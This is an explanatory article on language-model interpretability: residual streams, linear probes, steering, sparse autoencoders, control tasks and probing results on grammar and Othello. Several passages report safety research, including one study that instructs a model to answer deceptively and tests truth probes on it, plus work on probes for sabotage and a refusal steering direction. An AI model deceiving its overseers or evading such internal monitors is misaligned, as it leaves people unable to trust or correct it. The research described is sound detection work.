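# Probing, linear representations and sparse decomposition in language models

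## Activations, features and three ways to study them

Probing, steering and sparse decomposition are methods for finding out what the numbers inside a language model encode. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It turns each piece of the text into a long list of numbers and revises that list many times before making a prediction. Anyone with access to the model can record these numbers, but their meaning is harder to work out because the encoding emerged from training and no engineer chose it.

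Interpretability is the general name for research on what models learn and why they behave as they do. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) date the first great wave of probing to 2016–2019, when researchers mostly looked for grammar. By mid-2024, other groups were using sparse autoencoders, which need no labelled examples, on models with billions of parameters. Safety motivates much of the recent work, because a model's internal numbers might reveal a problem, such as deception, that doesn't show in its output.

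### From text to activations

Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. The first step is to split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has its own vector (an ordered list of numbers), called its embedding. GPT-2 small is an old OpenAI model that researchers still use because it takes little compute to run. It has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, according to *VASAE* (2026), a paper on naming the directions that sparse autoencoders find. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

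The vector at each token position then goes through the layers in order. A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so that the vector for "it" can pick up something from the noun that "it" refers to. The second part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time and transforms what it finds there. Both parts add their result to the vector and leave the old contents in place. If h(ℓ) stands for the vector after layer ℓ, then:

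h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + attention output of layer ℓ + MLP output of layer ℓ

This running vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. At any depth, the residual stream is simply the embedding plus everything that the layers have added so far. (Real models also rescale the vector before each part reads it. Most analyses leave this step out of the notation.)

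After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers, where the embedding goes straight to the unembedding. Such a model could learn only which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often comes after "Barack", so predictions that depend on earlier tokens need the layers.

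An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer and one token position. Counting one per layer, a text of 1,000 tokens produces 32,000 activations in Llama-3.1-8B, or about 131 million numbers. The width of these vectors varies less than model size. Among the 18 open models in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), width ranges from 2,880 to 8,192, and the model with the most parameters, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, is one of the two narrowest.

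The design of the residual stream gives no reason to expect each of the 4,096 numbers to have a meaning of its own. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour but completely different numbers. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions, which may involve all the numbers.

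### Features and dot products

A feature is a property of the input, such as whether a text is a question, how positive its mood is, or whether it is about dogs. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as a function that assigns a number to each text. By this definition, a feature exists whether or not any model encodes it.

Researchers use the word "feature" differently. Barez and colleagues reserve it for a structure inside the model that both predicts a concept and affects the output. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three working definitions without committing to any. Defining a feature in terms of the text alone is practical because it leaves experiments to determine whether a model encodes the feature and whether the model uses it.

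The simplest way for a model to encode a feature is to scale a fixed vector by the feature's value and add it to the activation. This vector is called the feature's representation vector. The linear representation hypothesis, which has several formal versions, is the claim that models generally encode features this way. The value can be read back by taking the dot product of the activation with a suitable vector, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. For example, the dot product of (2, 3) and (4, 1) is 8 + 3 = 11. Transformer layers also use dot products to read from the residual stream, so if a single dot product can recover a value, the next layer can pick it up in one step.

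Garg and colleagues illustrate the idea with two features, "cat" and "happy". The numbers below are made up to fit their picture, for a model with two-dimensional activations.

| Feature | Representation vector | Probe vector | Value in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (1, −0.75) | 1 |
| happy | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.25) | 0.5 |

For example, a text about a moderately happy cat has the feature values cat = 1 and happy = 0.5. Its activation is 1 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.3, 0.4).

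If we estimate "cat" by taking the activation's dot product with cat's representation vector, (1, 0), we get 1.3 instead of 1. The extra 0.3 comes from "happy", whose vector points partly in the same direction. This kind of error, where the presence of one feature distorts the reading of another, is called interference. The error is larger for "happy", where the same procedure gives 1.1 instead of 0.5.

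We can fix this by reading "cat" with a different vector, one at right angles to the representation vector of "happy". Its dot product with (1, 0) must be 1, so its first coordinate is 1. Its dot product with (0.6, 0.8) must be 0, so its second coordinate is −0.75. The dot product of (1, −0.75) with the activation is 1.3 − 0.3 = 1, the correct value for "cat". Similarly, (0, 1.25) gives the correct value of 0.5 for "happy". These two vectors are the probe vectors of the features.

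So each feature has a representation vector, which adds it to the activation, and a probe vector, which reads it out, and the two can point in quite different directions. Garg and colleagues show that accurate reading requires each probe vector to be nearly at right angles to the representation vectors of the other features. The representation vectors may overlap with one another, as they do here. With two features in two dimensions, the interference disappears. Real models probably hold more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, in which case some interference must remain.

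### Reading, changing and splitting an activation

In practice nobody hands the researcher the table above. There are only activations, and sometimes labels for the texts that produced them.

Researchers who have labels can train a linear probe. They collect texts with and without cats, record the model's activations, and fit a vector whose dot products with those activations match the labels as closely as possible. The model does not change. In the toy example, a good fit gives a vector close to (1, −0.75).

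Researchers can also change an activation. In steering, they add a vector to the activation while the model is running and observe how the output changes. Adding 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) to the cat text's activation gives (1.6, 0.8), for which the probe values are cat = 1 and happy = 1. The activation now represents a happier text that is just as much about a cat. Concept erasure removes a property so that no linear probe can detect it. Subtracting the same vector from the original activation leaves (1, 0), for which the "happy" value is zero.

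The choice of which vector to add matters a good deal. If the researcher steers with half of happy's *probe* vector, (0, 0.625), the activation becomes (1.3, 1.025), which reads as happy = 1.28 and cat = 0.53. The edit has raised happy but also reduced cat by nearly half.

Sparse decomposition doesn't use labels. It looks for a set of directions such that every activation is a weighted sum of just a few of them. One activation isn't enough to determine the directions. For example, (1.3, 0.4) is 1 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8), but it is also 1.3 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1), and it can be split in infinitely many other ways. A large collection of texts narrows the possibilities. If most texts are about cats or are happy, but rarely both, most activations fall on one of two lines, and an algorithm can find those lines. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that does this for thousands of directions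 at once. A person or another model still has to read the texts in which a given direction is strong to work out that it stands for "cat".

Garg and colleagues note that the three approaches rest on different assumptions. Steering assumes that features enter the activation as fixed vectors, while probing assumes that dot products can recover the features from the activation. The usual sparse autoencoder depends on both assumptions because it detects features with one set of vectors and rebuilds the activation with another.

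### Being encoded and being used

All of this work studies representations, meaning what an activation encodes, at which layers and token positions, and in what form. Circuit analysis studies how the parts of the model compute a result. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a part of the model's computational graph whose nodes are components or features and whose links are flows of information between them. A well-known example is a pair of attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) that together continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The two kinds of work overlap, since many recent circuit studies use features from sparse decomposition as nodes.

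*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates two claims that papers often conflate. The claim about formation is that a property can be read from the activation, and the claim about use is that the model's later computation relies on it. A successful probe supports only the claim about formation. For example, the vector (1, −0.75) would read "cat" perfectly from the toy activation even if no later layer used that information. A property can also be readable only because it usually occurs with something else that the model needs.

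Either claim also has to specify the model, the place in the model, the feature and the texts, because the result can depend on these choices. In an older example given by Lee and colleagues, word vectors from a system called GloVe solved 75% of analogies ("a is to b as c is to what?") on one test, but under 30% on a larger one.

The clearest evidence that a model can form a representation without relying on it comes from very small transformers. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket must match the last one still open. Probes could read the depth of nesting from the residual stream, with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, but deleting the directions that encoded depth did not lower accuracy.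 Blocking only the attention link from the closing bracket back to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by about one point.

When Sharma and colleagues intervened inside the attention calculation itself, they found that the depth and distance directions help determine where attention goes, so the model does not ignore depth. A two-layer model with one attention head per layer may be a poor guide to large models, though.

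Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for the same gap in Google's Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to answer true/false questions deceptively and used a probe that reads truth from its activations. They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, then ranked the features by how closely they lined up with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. On statements not used in the ranking, deleting the shared features flipped 12% of answers, compared with 9% for features only on the probe's list and 1% for random ones. The probe and the model do seem to depend on different features, but on these figures the features only on the probe's list still affected the model's answers much more than random ones did.

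A probe can also succeed earlier in training than the model's own answers do. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points during training. It measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes scored at least 0.98 from the earliest checkpoint, step 1,000 of 143,000, while the largest model's answers started at 0.52 and reached 0.91 only at the end of training. Adding the probe's direction to the activations had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint.

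Xun concludes that representations become readable before they become causal. The early probe scores do show that a property can be readable while the model is still close to guessing. The steering result is weaker evidence because Xun added the probe vector. As the cat text shows, the probe vector can differ from the vector by which the feature enters the activation, and adding it also disturbs other features. A null result therefore means that a good direction for reading can be a poor one for steering, and the model may still use the property.

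Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that they can use to steer a model, making it more or less likely to refuse a request. Barez and colleagues caution that this does not mean the direction is the only place where the model encodes refusal, or that it fully explains how the model does so.

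## How linear probes are trained and what their accuracy shows

Researchers tried linear probes on image networks before the method became standard for language models. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a separate linear classifier to each layer of a network that recognises objects in photographs. In the 50-layer network ResNet-50, the probe's error rate fell at almost every step, from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the deepest point they list.

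They also trained probes on a small digit-recognition network before training the network itself. Passing the images through its random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A probe can therefore do well on untrained layers, and much of the later debate about probe accuracy stems from this.

### Training a probe

To train a linear probe, a researcher first chooses the token and layer from which to take activations. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied whether Meta's LLaMA-2 models encode the truth of simple statements. In a model that processes text from left to right, an activation depends only on the text up to its own token, so a property of a whole statement can't appear before the statement ends. Marks and Tegmark chose the punctuation mark at the end, after finding that swapping activations around that position between prompts with true and false statements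 changed the model's answer. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they used layer 15. When they used the last word instead of the punctuation, activations sometimes grouped by the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" grouped together whether or not they were true.

Some researchers train probes at several layers instead of choosing one. For example, *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage and deception, fits one probe at each of six depths, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model.

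The next step is to collect labelled activations. Marks and Tegmark filled in templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", ran each statement through the model and recorded the activation. They trained the probe on 80% of a dataset and tested it on the other 20%. Testing on held-out data is essential because, if there are fewer training examples than the 4,096 numbers in an activation, some vector will almost always separate those examples perfectly, even when the labels are random.

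A linear probe gives each activation h a score, s = w · h + b, where w is the probe vector and b is a constant. A positive score means "true". Logistic regression chooses w and b to make the following loss as small as possible over N examples, where the label y is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones:

J = (1/N) × Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ))

A score of 3 gives a loss of about 0.05 if the statement is true and about 3.05 if it is false, so confident mistakes account for most of the loss. Alain and Bengio note that the problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local solution. Researchers usually add a penalty on the length of w to limit overfitting.

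The alternative is the difference-in-means vector, which needs no optimisation:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the mean activation of the true statements and μ⁻ is the mean of the false ones. To classify a new activation, the researcher takes its dot product with θ and checks which side of the midpoint it falls on.

Finally, the researcher measures accuracy or AUROC on the held-out examples. Reporting only the best layer's score inflates the result. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) shows this effect in probes of correctness in medical question answering. With real labels, the AUROC was 0.71 to 0.77. With shuffled training labels, it averaged 0.488 across all layers, which is about chance level, but the best layer still reached 0.622 in one case. Choosing the layer on separate validation data avoids this problem.

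### Why the two methods find different directions

In the toy model with the features "cat" and "happy", difference in means and logistic regression give different directions for "cat". The representation vectors were (1, 0) for "cat" and (0.6, 0.8) for "happy". If happy texts are equally common with and without cats, "happy" cancels out of the difference in means, which is then (1, 0), the representation vector for "cat". Logistic regression is fitted to separate the examples, and variation in "happy" makes them harder to separate. Its direction therefore tilts towards the probe vector (1, −0.75), whose readings don't change with "happy".

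Marks and Tegmark describe the same effect for truth and give a correction that turns one direction into the other:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

In this formula, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class, which describes how they vary for reasons unrelated to the label. The method is called linear discriminant analysis and dates from 1936. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the same direction with unlimited data if both classes have the same covariance. According to a lemma in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), the corrected and uncorrected directions are the same only if θ is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that multiplying θ by Σ changes its length but not its direction. This holds, for example, if all other variation is at right angles to θ.

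In real models, probes that accurately predict the same behavior can have very different directions. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions from a developer and a user, and trained probes to predict which one it would follow. At their best layers, difference in means reached a balanced accuracy of 0.81, logistic regression 0.92 and the corrected difference in means 0.97. The average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.07 between difference in means and logistic regression, and 0.02 between the corrected and uncorrected difference in means. Two random directions in a space this size typically score about 0.01.

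Logistic regression and the corrected version should agree in theory, but their similarity was only 0.30. Limited data probably explains part of this. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) fitted directions separately on two halves of the same data. On English text in one model, the two difference-in-means vectors had an agreement of 0.86, compared with 0.52 for the two logistic regression vectors. So a probe can be accurate even when the data don't determine its direction well.

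### Control tasks

A probe has its own trainable numbers, so it may learn a task from the labels instead of revealing something the model has worked out. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied part-of-speech tagging, where each word in a sentence gets one of 45 grammatical labels, such as singular noun. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always be a preposition. No language model has any reason to encode these tags, so a probe can only get them right by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

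selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested activations from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They compared linear probes with MLP probes, which are small neural networks. They also trained probes to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. This task involves pairs of words, so the simplest probe for it is bilinear, using one matrix to compare two activations.

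| Task | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The large MLP was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe at part-of-speech tagging, but it was far better at memorising random tags. The MLP's high part-of-speech accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo's representations. The linear probe also memorised many of the random tags, with 71.2% accuracy on this control task.

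Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe uses the word's identity as a shortcut. On an untrained version of the network, accuracy was 96.3% and selectivity only 20.6.

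Some researchers dispute the use of selectivity to choose probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that the best possible probe for the control task is a lookup table. Selectivity therefore penalises memorisation, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where the measure seems to fail. Its method, which uses the language model itself as the probe, scored 74.48% on the random tags and so looked unselective, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

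Control tasks are still used, and Barez and colleagues present them as a baseline for probe accuracy. The random labels need to preserve any shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when transplanted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To control for this, the paper shuffles labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis outperformed this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.28 on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model.

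Shuffling labels across all examples, as the medical study did, is a weaker test because it breaks the link between the labels and everything else, including any spurious pattern. A probe that relied on such a pattern would also fall to chance, so the fall to 0.488 doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the probe detects correctness rather than a spurious pattern.

### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures that effort in bits. Suppose Alice has the activations and their labels, while Bob has only the activations. The effort is the number of bits Alice must send for Bob to recover all the labels. A good probe shortens the message because a label takes −log₂ p bits to send if the probe gives it probability p. That is 1 bit at p = 0.5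 and about 0.014 bits at p = 0.99.

Bob doesn't have the probe, however, so the message has to account for it as well. In the online version of the method, Alice sends a first small block of labels without any probe. Both of them train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the data runs out. With K possible labels and t₁ examples in the first block, the total length is:

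L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1, given their activations)

Here pᵢ is the probe trained on blocks 1 to i. The first block is 0.1% of the data, and the amount sent roughly doubles each time. If the pattern is simple, the probe learns it from the early blocks, and the remaining labels take few bits to encode. Another version, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights.

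Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with a large MLP probe. On ELMo's word embeddings (layer 0), accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real ones, at 96.3% against 93.7%. The online code was shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits against 302 for the random ones. At layer 1, the code lengths were 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs at layer 0, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight, and code length ranked them correctly in all ten.

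Code length also separates trained models from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, layer 1 of the trained ELMo had an accuracy of 97.8% and an online code of 192 kilobits, compared with 95.7% and 294 kilobits for a version with random weights above the embeddings. The two versions of the method, variational and online coding, sometimes rank the models differently. For coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing) at layer 2, the variational code was slightly shorter for the random model, at 54.3 kilobits against 56.8, while the online code was shorter for the trained one.

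### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which is that the distinction between a probe that reads information and one that learns the task doesn't exist in information theory. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a property T and a representation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property T before seeing the representation R, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. By the data-processing inequality, a computation can't add information about T to its input. A model computes its activations from the sentence, so the activations can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. They contain exactly as much if no two sentences produce the same activations.

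Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different inputs always produce different activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) later proved this for transformer language models in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They also found no collisions in billions of tests on six models, and built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input text from the activations. Their result holds from initialisation, so a network with random weights also preserves the whole input. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that the activations uniquely determine the input text, but that computing it efficiently is difficult.

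Asking whether the activations contain information about a property is therefore not a useful way to compare layers, or even trained and untrained models. If the aim is to estimate mutual information, the best probe is the most accurate one, regardless of its size.

Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues suggest why ease of extraction matters. They trained large probes on BERT, a 2018 model from Google, and on fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. For English parts of speech, the probes reduced uncertainty from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. But in six of the 11 languages, uncertainty was lower with fastText. BERT's activations determine the word and hence its fastText vector, so in theory BERT can't do worse. It did worse here because the probes had limited training data and the information was easier to learn from fastText.

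Alain and Bengio had made a similar point by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's raw data. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person could recognize the lion in time to react only from the photograph. Pimentel and colleagues accept that probing should study how easily information can be extracted, and ask for a precise definition of ease. One candidate is description length. Another is whether a single dot product is enough, which is what linear probing tests. Transformer layers also read the residual stream with dot products. On this view, a failed linear probe shows only that the property isn't available in that form. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about which probe to use, with some arguing for the simplest and others for the most powerful.

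### Correlated labels

Even a simple, selective probe may read the wrong property. Suppose a model encodes "happy" with the vector (0.6, 0.8) and doesn't encode "cat" at all. A researcher who wants to find "cat" collects 100 texts, and most of those that mention cats are happy.

| Text | Number | Activation | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, happy | 45 | (0.6, 0.8) | Cat |
| Cat, not happy | 5 | (0, 0) | No cat |
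| No cat, happy | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | Cat |
| No cat, not happy | 45 | (0, 0) | No cat |

The "cat" probe is 90% accurate, although it detects only happiness. It will also score about 90% on held-out texts from the same source. With shuffled labels its accuracy falls to about 50%, as it should, and its description length is short because the rule is simple. The mean activation is (0.54, 0.72) for cat texts and (0.06, 0.08) for the others, so the difference in means is (0.48, 0.64), exactly along the "happy" direction. The error shows up only when the correlation changes. If cats are equally common in happy and unhappy texts, accuracy drops to 50%.

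If the model encoded "cat" as (1, 0), the difference in means would be (1.48, 0.64), still pulled towards "happy". Logistic regression would give (1, −0.75), because that direction separates the four groups with the widest margin. Difference in means recovers the representation vector only when other features are balanced across the labels.

A probe can score well by detecting a property that correlates with its target, then do poorly on data where that correlation doesn't hold. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes to grade the proficiency of language learners from their writing. Agreement with the true grades, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged 0.587 on texts from the training sources and 0.379 on texts from other sources. The paper attributes the drop to probes that had picked up the language and topic of the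 texts. Marks and Tegmark deliberately produced a similar failure by training a probe to tell likely text from unlikely text. The probe detected true statements about Spanish vocabulary well, because truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95 there in the largest model. It did worse than chance on some datasets where likely statements tended to be false.

One remedy is to balance the training data. Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated statements, which reverse the link between truth and likelihood, improved accuracy on other datasets. It also helps to compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the suspected shortcuts. In the study of conflicting instructions, Balp-Straffon and colleagues predicted which instruction the model followed with a balanced accuracy of 0.80, using the type of conflict, the wording styles and which side gave which instruction, but no activations.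 The best probe reached 0.97, which is 47 points above chance but 17 points above this more relevant baseline.

### The encoding probe

Another option is to run the regression backwards. Neuroscientists have long predicted brain activity from known features of a stimulus, and *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) proposed doing the same with neural networks. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, developed the idea into what they call an encoding probe. It takes a list of known features for each token and uses ridge regression, a form of linear regression with a penalty on large weights, to predict the whole activation. The measure is the share of variation that the prediction misses:

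unexplained variance = squared error of the prediction ÷ total variation of the activations

The researcher then removes one set of features, refits the regression and measures how much the unexplained variance rises. The increase is what that set contributes beyond all the others.

In the 100-text example, a regression on "cat" and "happy" explains all the variance in the activations. Removing "cat" doesn't change the fit, but removing "happy" leaves 36% of the variance unexplained. The encoding probe therefore identifies the feature the model encodes, but only if the researcher listed it. If the researcher had listed only "cat", it would appear to explain 64% of the variance.

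Shen and colleagues applied the method to BERT and to versions of wav2vec2, a speech model. Ordinary probes on wav2vec2 identified the speaker with a balanced accuracy of 94.5% and the speech sound with 70.3%. These scores aren't comparable, because the tasks differ in difficulty and in the number of possible answers. The encoding probe measures both on the same scale, and it showed that the speech sound contributed more than the speaker. When Shen and colleagues trained the model further to identify speakers, its top layers encoded almost nothing else. An ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds from those layers, even though speech sounds now accounted for a negligible share of the variation.

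Shen and colleagues also tested whether probes for grammar merely detect word identity. The two are strongly related, and a word's fastText vector alone predicts its part of speech with 62.8% accuracy. Removing the grammatical features raised the unexplained variance in both BERT and the speech models even when the fastText vectors stayed in, though removing the fastText vectors raised it more. They conclude that the models encode grammar beyond what the words explain. However, the grammatical features include the word's position in the sentence, which BERT receives directly as part of its input, so some of the effect may not be due to grammar.

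The size of a feature set also affects its apparent contribution. Compressing the fastText vectors from 100 numbers to 25 left about 57% of their contribution in wav2vec2, and compressing them to 10 left about 29%. Shen and colleagues therefore trust comparisons of the same feature across models more than rankings of different features within one model.

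## What probes have found about grammar, board positions, places, dates and truth

### Grammar

Most early probes predicted a label for one word at a time. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether activations encode the grammar of a whole sentence. This grammar can be represented as a parse tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. A blog post on the method, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". In the tree, "chef" is one link from "was". "Store" is next to "was" in the sentence but four links from it in the tree, because the path runs through "to", "went" and "chef".

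The structural probe is a single matrix B, the same for every sentence. It defines a distance between any two words i and j with activations hᵢ and hⱼ:

d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Training adjusts B so that these distances match the number of links between the words as closely as possible. Squared distance suits trees because each link can have its own perpendicular direction. For example, "was" could be at (0, 0, 0, 0), "chef" at (1, 0, 0, 0), "went" at (1, 1, 0, 0), "to" at (1, 1, 1, 0) and "store" at (1, 1, 1, 1). The squared distance between any two of these words then equals the number of links between them.

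To recover the tree of a new sentence, the researcher computes the distance between every pair of words and finds the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total distance. The score is the share of links that are correct, regardless of their direction and type. Hewitt and Manning tested the probe on newspaper sentences.

| Source of the tree | Correct links (%) |
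|---|---|
| Linking each word to the next, with no model | 48.9 |
| ELMo's word embeddings, without context | 26.8 |
| The same embeddings passed through a layer with random weights | 59.8 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

The gap between the random layer and the trained models suggests that the probe doesn't simply learn to parse from any informative input. The tree also takes up only a small part of the activation, since accuracy stopped improving once B had 64 to 128 rows, while BERT-large's activations have 1,024 numbers.

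Critics questioned whether the probe detects grammar. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) replaced words in the test sentences with invented ones of the same grammatical form, in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". The scores of a closely related probe fell by an average of 15.4 points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, so it must have relied partly on what words mean. BERT still beat a baseline without context by 20.4 points. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell say the drop may reflect a weakness of the probes, which had been trained only on normal sentences.

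The probe is also biased towards words that are close together. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, found that three words between subject and verb cut accuracy by about 40 points in tests on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, scored each type of grammatical link separately in five models. Scores were highest for links within set phrases and lowest for links between clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". The distance between the words and the variety of words that can head the link explained most of the differences. The single overall score therefore hides large failures on complex sentences.

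There is also evidence that the probe finds structure absent from its training labels. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained structural probes on 13 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen families and compared questions such as "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" In every model, the probe put the person eating closest to the verb "eat" or "ate" in the "think" question, further away in the "see" question and furthest in the "expect" question. The labels can't explain this difference because they place the two words one link apart in all three questions. A linguistic theory about how clauses form units does predict it, though the effects are modest, at about 5–20% of the distance.

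It is less clear whether models rely on these trees. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, compared structural probe scores in 32 models with the models' ability to give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. The probe scores explained only about 5% of the variation in this ability between models, and the relationship wasn't statistically significant. Each model could still be using its trees, since all of them may encode enough structure for the test.

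A simpler probe classifies sentences only as grammatical or ungrammatical. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) took the difference between the mean activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in 25 models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 and Qwen3. The resulting direction separated the two groups and also worked for other kinds of grammatical error and, to some degree, for other languages. Related properties such as plausibility did not fully explain the separation.

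### Board positions

It is easier to know what a model ought to represent in a board game than in natural text, because the moves determine the position exactly. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps between two of the player's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only lists of moves, with no board or rules, and learned to predict the next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

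Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best linear probe was wrong on 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% error of a linear probe on a network with random weights. A small neural network used as a probe was wrong on only 1.7%, compared with 25.5% on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

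The model also uses this representation. Li and colleagues altered the activations until the nonlinear probe's output changed for one square, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 with unaltered activations.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels from black and white to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. According to Lee and colleagues, linear probes in this follow-up reached only 62–75% with the colour labels but 99% with the new ones. The two sets of labels are related as follows:

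| Player to move | Colour of disc | Owner of disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Mine |
| Black | White | Yours |
| White | Black | Yours |
| White | White | Mine |

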